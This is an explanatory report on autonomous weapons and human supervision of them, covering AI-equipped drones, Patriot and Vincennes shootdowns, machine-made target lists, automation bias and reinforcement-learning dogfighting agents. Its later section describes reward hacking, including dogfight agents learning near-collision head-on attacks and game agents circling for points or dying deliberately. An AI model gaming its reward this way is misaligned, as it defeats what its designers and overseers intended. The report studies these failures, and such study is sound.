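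NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) reports that he expects the technology to reach the Shahed next, a larger drone that Russia launches in waves of several hundred. Computers are unlikely to be the obstacle, since some versions of the Jetson Orin cost $249 and Ukrainian investigators have linked the module to four families of Russian weapons. Finding the module in a weapon does not prove that the weapon picks its own targets, because the module can also run navigation or target lock. Ukraine has been testing its own system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister.

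US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 that he wanted a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November. The team is to discuss new powers with Congress by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. The command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

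The command does not exist yet. According to National Law Review, the president can set it up under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the commander needs Senate confirmation, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with narrower acquisition powers. The Army already has orders to field its own systems faster by fiscal year 2028, including autonomous artillery and missile units, combat vehicles and reconnaissance.

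In these plans for buying and organising unmanned systems, the word "autonomous" covers much more than target selection. A supply boat that steers itself counts as autonomous, and many of the cheap drones the Pentagon wants are flown by people. The published milestones do not mention letting weapons attack without approval. Tan knew of no report that American forces had deployed an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, although the Pentagon had not directly ruled it out. Still, a command created to field large numbers of drones quickly will face the same jamming as the armies in Ukraine, and will have the same reasons to let drones attack without approval.

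### Whether any of them has a wider goal

The Harpy selects its own target. The "Terminator" quadcopters also did, if the reports are right, and the V2U and the antenna-less Molniya very probably do. It is unclear whether the Kargu-2 and some of the Spiderweb drones do, and the evidence suggests at most that the SGR-A1 is able to. The amount of choice varies greatly among the first four. The Harpy can attack only a radar, the Molniya apparently had one petrol station to search, and the quadcopters could attack anything their software recognised along a stretch of front.

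Nothing known about these weapons suggests a goal beyond the current target. The detector scores what is in the frame, the tracker keeps a record of an object only while following it, and the guidance steers towards one box. When a drone loses its target behind a hedge and finds it again, the tracker has only matched a new box to the last few it stored, though the drone may seem determined. None of these steps includes a count of targets destroyed, a plan for the next sortie or an estimate of what the operator may do.

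The V2U's group flight comes closest to wider decision-making, because each drone responds to other drones as well as to a target. But a drone can follow the markings on a neighbour's wing without any information about the group's purpose. If the software also divided targets among the drones, it would need some record of which targets the group had already hit, and the published evidence doesn't show that it keeps one.

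Even so, people cannot always stop these weapons. An operator who sees children run towards the petrol station cannot call off a Molniya that was built without a receiver. The crew knew this when they launched it. Unlike the agents in the off-switch experiments, the drone has not learned to avoid a recall.

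## Human supervision of weapons and of machine-made target lists

The crew of the antenna-less Molniya could no longer control it after launch. Most missile batteries and naval guns have crews who can stop them, and armed forces usually cite those crews as proof that people remain in control. But being able to stop a weapon helps only if someone notices the mistake and acts in time.

### The control loop

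Safety engineers describe supervision as a loop. An operator chooses an action, such as an order to hold fire, based on a mental picture of what the weapon is doing. A switch or radio link carries the order to the weapon, and screens show the result, which the operator uses to correct the picture. If this loop takes longer than the weapon needs to do damage, the operator cannot intervene in time.

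Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding the weak points in such loops. Older methods mostly identify parts that might break, whereas STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that contain AI. An analyst lists the harms to prevent, draws the control loops, works out how each command could lead to harm, and then looks for the causes.

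A command can go wrong in four ways. The crew of the tractor drone might never send a recall, or might send one needlessly and let real tanks through. The recall might arrive after the dive has begun. Or the crew might ground the drones but lift the order before an engineer has fixed the software. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to avoid with AI, because it can act much faster than its supervisors.

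The reasons can lie in any part of the loop:

| Part of the loop | How it can break | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for deciding | It is too slow or out of date, or people will not stop a system they depend on | A commander keeps faulty drones flying because nothing else can stop enemy armour |
| Operator's picture | The operator overrates the system or misses a change in its surroundings | The crew trusts software that nobody has tested in snow |
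| Command | It arrives late, in the wrong form or not at all | Jamming blocks a recall |
| Weapon | It does not respond as its designers intended | The drone receives the recall but finishes its dive |
| Feedback | It is missing, late or wrong | The crew sees the label "armoured vehicle" but no picture |

Under this approach, people have lost control whenever a supervised system goes outside the safety limits they set, whether the AI resisted them or made a mistake. This is much broader than Bengio and colleagues' definition. The approach also allows for control to decay long before an accident. Crews can grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, and their understanding of the system becomes outdated, until one event exposes several weaknesses at once.

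Barrett and colleagues worked out in detail only the simplest arrangement, in which a person directly supervises a system that contains AI. A missile battery roughly fits that description. They left a different arrangement, in which software advises the person who decides, for later work.

### Five seconds to decide

Suppose a missile flies at 1,000 metres a second towards a ship whose radar detects it 30 kilometres away. It will arrive in 30 seconds. The ship's computer needs 15 seconds to classify the object, and an interceptor needs 10 seconds to reach it:

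time to decide = distance ÷ speed − classification − interceptor flight = 30 − 15 − 10 = 5 seconds

Even this estimate is generous, because it allows the interceptor to meet the missile right beside the ship. If four missiles arrived together, a single operator would have little more than one second for each. If a single missile flew twice as fast, it would arrive just as the computer finished classifying it. A radar that detected the slower missile at 60 kilometres would give the crew 35 seconds. Software that classified it in 5 seconds would give them 15, but it would have fewer radar measurements and might be wrong more often.

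A weapon's mode determines what happens when its operator does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot, a mobile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, holds fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains the two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). If an operator had five seconds to respond to an incoming missile and hesitated throughout, the missile would get through in semi-automatic mode, while the Patriot would launch an interceptor in automatic mode.

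A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. If the ship's system allowed this and fired after the five seconds, the crew would have only those 5 seconds to approve a shot but nearly 15 to stop a mistaken one. The extra time would help only if they kept looking for evidence of a mistake after the launch.

In five seconds, an operator can press a button but can't ask headquarters whether a friendly aircraft is nearby. People therefore make most of the useful decisions earlier, when they choose the mode, the routes for friendly aircraft and the criteria the computer uses to identify a missile.

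### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its programmers had set broad criteria to cover the many such missiles in use worldwide, and the descending jet met them. The crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile coming straight at them. The aircraft did not answer the system's electronic request to identify itself. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence,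 as their rules allowed.

The Tornado probably failed to answer because its identification equipment had lost power, a fault that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The battery could have checked a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery.

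*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis supervised by Leveson, applies the theory behind STPA to the case. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback, and an accurate model of the thing under control. The Patriot crew could hold their fire, but their feedback and model were both wrong. They believed a missile was attacking them and that the encrypted code would identify any friendly aircraft. On their screen, a friendly jet with a broken transponder looked the same as an enemy missile. McCarthy thinks the radio relay was too slow for the crew to check the target with headquarters.

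Accounts differ on how long the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says the crew had less than 10 seconds, perhaps counting from a later moment than the British inquiry did. More time would have helped mainly because the aircraft was about to change course. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

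The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to FlightGlobal, the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. The British inquiry considered them fully trained, but found that their training had focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi weapons or false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence.

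### The order to ready the launchers

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second check before each shot.

On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and steered into it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

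Because of the standby rule, the ordinary command to ready a launcher also fired it if the computer was in automatic mode and a target was already on the screen. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight, but Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight. The pilot's father, an Air Force veteran, did not hold the soldiers responsible either, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

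In that campaign, US Patriot units fired on nine real ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so the Patriot units shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Real targets were so rare that even this very low error rate made a large share of the engagements wrong, as with the drone searching for two tanks among a hundred other vehicles. The board wrote that a largely automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions.

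Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where airliners and friendly jets do not fly. The Army told units not to use the mode when it first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, but reversed this after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles and became convinced that it worked. Hawley warned against the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything.

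After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more in that war, which prevented further mistakes. But getting permission from another headquarters can easily take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar limits were still in force in 2017. In Britain, the RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

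The Army also added checks to the firing process and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much. A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During a 2006 test of new software meant to fix the problems, Hawley's team saw crews shoot down simulated friendly aircraft in conditions like those of 2003. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated weapon.

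### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and displays, had collected accurate information. The crew misread it, unlike the Patriot crews, who believed a computer that was wrong.

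The Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used, and climbed towards the Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats. A crew member picked up a transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the Airbus was not sending that code. An operator had to move the identification equipment's search window by hand to follow a target, and the window was probably still on the area around the airfield, where another aircraft may have sent the code. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label.

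When the Airbus was about 12 to 15 nautical miles away, the sailor who relayed tactical information reported that it was losing altitude. It was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. Three other crew members also believed it was descending, though perhaps not independently. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the crew had also mistaken the airliner's speed for a fighter's.

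The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the findings, doubted that the altitude error had determined Rogers's decision to fire. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. If the chairman was right, an accurate reading might not have saved the airliner. Much of the problem was that Aegis could locate an aircraft but not identify it.

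The display also made the misreading easier, because it made accurate sensor data hard to take in quickly. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare changing numbers while the ship heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots. The chairman recommended that the Navy consider adding that information to the screens.

The same kind of accident happened again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own F/A-18s over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many causes, some of them systemic.

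### Lists of targets

An officer who approves a target from a list made by a decision-support system is also supervising a machine, even though the system is in form a passive tool. Such systems give people more time than a missile does, but the pace of the work can shorten the time for each decision almost as much as a missile's speed does.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, software that rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A check of several hundred cases had found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

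At that pace, a single reviewer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 people on it did not belong there. Checking that a target is male would catch some errors, such as a phone that a militant had passed on to a woman, but would miss a civilian man wrongly listed because his contacts and movements resembled those of a militant.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful. The dispute is partly about terminology, because software that cross-references records can also rank suspects. The more important disagreement is about what the reviewers did. The officers were anonymous,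 the army has not published records of review times, and its rules do not show how long reviewers spent on each target.

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video automatically. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the company Palantir later took it over, and it grew into the Maven Smart System, which NATO also uses. Maven gathers information from many sensors on one screen and helps officers take a target from detection to attack. Armed forces have since added language models to this kind of command software.

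Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an American targeting officer could approve about 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. It also reported that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. In the same year, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described the corps's goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to select or reject targets. If the roughly 20 people in its targeting cell shared the work equally, each would have about 72 seconds per decision.

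Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* repeats a US Central Command claim that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, and credits AI-assisted systems with helping to reach that pace. At 1,000 targets a day, one reviewer working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each target, and ten reviewers splitting the list would have about 14 minutes for each.

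These averages do not measure how carefully anyone checked the targets. Planners had probably prepared many of them long before the first strike, particularly fixed ones such as air bases, and may have spent days on some. Time spent checking on the day of the attack matters more for mobile launchers and for any building whose use might have changed since an analyst last looked. It is also unclear how many of the 1,000 targets were proposed by software.

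### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice over one's own judgement. It can make people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in 1999 with 80 students in a simulated flying task. Half of the students had a computer aid that was usually right. These students noticed 59 per cent of the events that the aid failed to report, while students who had only the instruments noticed 97 per cent. Students with the aid followed its wrong recommendations about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

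In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Participants' choices also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and whether the system was described as well tested.

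The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results are weak evidence of how often a trained officer would defer. They suggest that a short course on AI could be worse than none if it teaches people what the software can do but not how it fails.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which a total of 558 participants carried out a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and the participant had to decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is chance level.

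Professional training does not remove the effect. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those whose advice contained no deliberate errors averaged 84.9 per cent, while those who got wrong advice in half of the cases averaged 73.3 per cent. In another 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. An officer who can approve a target with a click, but must write a justification for rejecting one, has a similar incentive to approve.

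Deferring to a machine is often sensible. If software is right nine times in ten and a tired analyst seven times in ten, the analyst will usually do better to follow the software, but then the review adds nothing. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. The approved list contains 855 right targets and 70 wrong ones, so its error rate is 7.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if the reviewer had approved everything.

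### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude that last kind of reviewer. The British organisation Article 36 introduced it into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013, and states have never agreed on a definition. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) warns that adding a person at the end of an automated process may create only the appearance of control. Doing so also draws attention away from earlier stages, such as choosing and preparing data, where people decide much of what the final reviewer will see.

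In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly, using two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects. The tractor drone fails the first condition because the reason to spare a tractor does not affect whether it dives. The Patriot batteries of 2003 arguably failed both, since their crews had learned to trust the classifications without question.

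A commander needs an easier way to measure how well people review target lists. In airport security, software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into a real X-ray image, and supervisors count how many the staff find. An army could likewise put known false targets on a list, with a safeguard to prevent a strike on them, and record how many its reviewers reject. If the reviewers approve nearly all of the false targets in the time available, their review gives little control, whatever the rules require.

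### Human error or lost control

These cases have two interpretations. The first is that people made mistakes in using tools. When the findings on the Vincennes leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the sailors. This interpretation holds people responsible because they can answer for what they do, and it fits with Aegis and target lists having no aims. The second is that people lost control even though no agent took it from them. They could no longer reliably achieve what they intended, which is enough for a loss of control under Chin and colleagues' four conditions.

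One way to decide whether the crew or the arrangement was at fault is to imagine another competent crew in the same place. It is reasonable to call a mistake human error if most crews would have avoided it, and to blame mainly the arrangement if most would have repeated it. The Patriot shootdowns look like failures of the arrangement, because Hawley foresaw them and other crews made similar errors in the 2006 test. The Vincennes is harder to classify. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat, but his ship, unlike the Vincennes, was not in a gunfight. Replacing a reviewer who has 20 seconds and a name on a screen with a better officer would probably not help much.

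But a commander may have chosen a bad arrangement deliberately. If senior officers knew that one name in ten was wrong and accepted that in exchange for speed, the army had not lost control, even though the reviewers had little. That decision would be a matter for the law of war. The army would have lost control if commanders wrongly believed that the reviews were catching the errors.

People without such tools also kill the wrong people. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and killed 42 people. In August 2021 American forces watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike on it killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In Iraq in 2003 an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. More time and human attention do not guarantee a correct decision, and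 a tool that improved on these results could save lives. The Belfer Center's study group describes systems that look for civilians and protected sites and can pause an attack.

A fair comparison has to include the number of strikes as well as the error rate. Suppose officers working without software approve 30 targets an hour, as in Bloomberg's report, and 10 per cent, or 3 an hour, are wrong. With software they approve 80, and even if only 8 per cent are wrong, that is 6.4 an hour. To avoid adding to the mistakes made each hour, the software would have to bring the error rate down to 3.75 per cent or lower. If the army would eventually have struck the same targets without the software, the lower error rate means fewer mistakes in total. But the army can still kill more people by mistake, even with a lower error rate, if the software leads it to strike targets it would otherwise have left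 alone.

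## Systems that learn before and after deployment

The Patriot's computer applied the same rules every day in 2003, so a better-trained crew could have learned when to doubt it. Supervision is harder if the software changes after its crew has learned how it behaves. People often call such software "adaptive", a word they use for four different things.

### Four kinds of adaptation

| Kind | What changes | Example |
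|---|---|---|
| Reacting with fixed parameters | Only the output | A missile turns when its target turns |
| Learning before use | The parameters, during training | Developers train a policy in a simulator and then freeze it |
| Retraining between missions | The parameters, when engineers load a new version | A test aircraft flies with new software each morning |
| Continual learning in the field | The parameters, during use and without an engineer | A drone revises its criteria for a tank after each strike |

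Every guided weapon adjusts its course using sensor data, and weapons with image recognition also depend on learning before deployment, because developers train the detector and install a fixed copy. Policies trained by reinforcement learning have flown test aircraft, but nobody has publicly documented one choosing targets in combat. Engineers routinely retrain these policies during flight tests. Armies at war probably retrain the models in their drones too, though outsiders can't easily distinguish a retrained model from an ordinary software fix.

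No one has publicly documented a fielded weapon that learns continually. Homeland Security Newswire notes that most AI systems are static, and that neither the "Terminator" quadcopters nor the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was adapting to battlefield data.

### How a dogfighting policy learns

The best-documented combat policies come from the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams trained software to fly simulated F-16s in close-range gun fights. DIGIT reports that the rules barred the programs from learning during the missions, so the contest was between static models. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won, and Lockheed Martin came second. Each company's program also beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

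Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how they built the Lockheed agent. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, along with readings such as its own fuel, and set the throttle and control surfaces. An aircraft did damage automatically, without firing a gun, whenever its opponent was in a narrow cone ahead of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second fell steadily from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it flew below 1,000 feet, and the fight was a draw if neither had lost after five minutes.

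An untrained program almost never points its nose at the enemy, so it would almost never score and would have nothing to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for steps that a fighter pilot would recognise as progress, a technique called reward shaping. Depending on the policy, the program gained points for getting behind its opponent, closing in from there and holding it in the cone. It lost points for letting the opponent aim at it, and for flying low. At a height of *h* feet, the low-flying penalty was

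4 ÷ (1 + e^((*h* − 1,300)/20))

This comes to 0.03 points at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 and 3.97 at 1,200, so the program was losing points well before it reached the height at which it would lose the fight.

They used different mixtures of these rewards to train one policy that manoeuvred for a position behind the enemy and two that concentrated on shooting. They then froze all three and trained a fourth to choose among them ten times a second. The programs first fought easy opponents with scripted moves, and later fought earlier versions of themselves and imitations of rival teams' agents. A single policy could take a month to train.

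*AI Versus Ace* says Heron's agent had flown 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of combat experience. Twelve years is about 380 million seconds, so each fight would have lasted less than a tenth of a second. The 4 billion were more likely single decisions, made at roughly ten per second.

### Exploiting a reward without a wider aim

The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, American pilots normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. These rules prevent accidents, but keeping a distance also matters in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

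Lockheed's two shooting policies also learned to attack head-on, and Pope and colleagues traced this to the reward. The policy that manoeuvred for position earned points for being behind the enemy and lost points for getting too close while there. The shooting policies' reward included neither term. Pope and colleagues also don't list collision among the ways to lose. Heron trained its agent for the same contest, so the same gap may explain its tactic.

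Changing one number in the reward can change which tactic training favours. Suppose a system gains 1 point for a kill and loses 1 for being killed. In 100 fights, a head-on attacker gets 70 kills, is killed 20 times and collides with its opponent 10 times. A patient attacker gets 50 kills, is killed 10 times and draws the other 40. With no penalty for collisions, the head-on attacker averages 0.5 points per fight and the patient one 0.4, so training favours the head-on attack. With a 2-point penalty for each collision, the head-on attacker's average falls to 0.3 and training favours patience.

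Researchers call it reward hacking when a program earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018) gives two examples from video games. A program steering a speedboat went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. Another, playing Road Runner, learned to get its character killed to stay on the first level, where it could score more points than on the second.

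None of these programs needed a plan to cheat. Training makes an action more likely if higher scores tend to follow it, whatever the reason for the scores. The dogfighting agent can still fly into another aircraft, even though it lacks the information it would first need to resist shutdown. Its inputs describe two aircraft and include nothing about a commander, crew or off switch.

Whether the head-on attack was a flaw depends on what the owner wants. An air force with cheap unmanned aircraft might gladly trade one for an enemy fighter, in which case the agent found a good tactic that human pilots had reason to avoid. The danger is that the designers may never have decided whether such a trade was acceptable, because they did not notice that the reward didn't specify this.

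A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, said the winning program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics chips, probably because the chips round numbers differently. At fifty decisions a second, these differences grew until some wins became losses. The team reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

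### Flying the X-62A

In December 2022 DARPA's contractors loaded combat policies into the X-62A, an F-16 that the Air Force had modified for experiments. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the flights that followed as the agency's first with AI controlling a real fighter. Those flights led to dogfights in September 2023 against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

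Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the earlier simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. A simulated F-16 doesn't break unless programmers model structural failure, so a program could have learned to win with turns that would damage a real one. Engineers added airframe load limits before the live dogfights.

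The aircraft also had a safety system from the 1990s that did not depend on the AI. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said the team deliberately did not change this system while everything else was new. He could therefore rate each test as no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight, even though he called the AI agents "completely unproven".

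Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, mentions further limits, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. To qualify for live flight, an agent had to win more than 90 per cent of simulated or other test fights that it began with an advantage, and die in fewer than 10 per cent of those it began on the defensive. Pilots still found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the target, and engineers added it to the AI's training. Shield AI says this immediately improved precision and safety.

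The programme's manager said the pilots never had to take control from the AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) also reports that nobody used the safety switch in the dogfights. Neither statement covers how often the automatic limits disengaged the software.

This arrangement worked because engineers can measure whether an aircraft is too low, too fast or too close to another. Target recognition has no equivalent measurable limits. An independent monitor could stop the tractor drone from leaving its ten-kilometre square, but it could stop the drone from hitting a tractor only if it recognised tractors more reliably than the drone does.

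The X-62A also had an easier task than a combat aircraft would. Gregory Search, an Air Force test pilot, notes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the AI received its opponent's position and movements directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, instead of working them out from radar or cameras. A combat aircraft would have to track an enemy that does not share its position, using sensors that give false warnings and lose targets.

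### Newer aircraft in 2025 and 2026

Later tests have removed some of these simplifications. In autumn 2025 the Air Force and Lockheed Martin flew about half a dozen X-62A flights in a project called Have Remy, in which AI agents tried to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that engineers had trained dozens of agents in simple simulators with randomly varied conditions, hoping that the real aircraft would fall within the range the agents had already met. Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots. But one agent that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A pilot flying alongside might not have predicted this manoeuvre, though it was not necessarily a mistake.

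In April 2026, an AI agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, as Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. A parallel test included stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

The Air Force's main programme for putting this kind of autonomy into service is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an unmanned jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force awarded the first production contracts to Anduril and General Atomics in June 2026. In July, Anduril's YFQ-44A fired an inert missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). General Atomics' YFQ-42A has since fired the same type of missile from inside its fuselage (Stassis, Defense News, 1 December). In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad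 orders, and its software worked out the manoeuvres. The Air Force aims to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 (ExecutiveGov, *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*).

The U.S. Air Force says in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" because a human operator makes every decision to release one. In the same release, a general praises its ability to carry out the weapon employment sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks an enemy aircraft and the software handles the positioning and timing of the shot, which Directive 3000.09 would class as semi-autonomous. If the parameters were an area of airspace and a type of aircraft, the software would be selecting the target. The release describes what the aircraft does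 in flight but not how its developers trained it, so it is not evidence that the aircraft uses a learned combat policy like the X-62A's.

### What clean trials can prove

Suppose a weapon fails with probability *p* in each engagement, and the engagements are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

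*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 10 in 10,000 engagements. It could also be zero, since the formula gives only an upper limit. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit from 10 to about 16 in 10,000.

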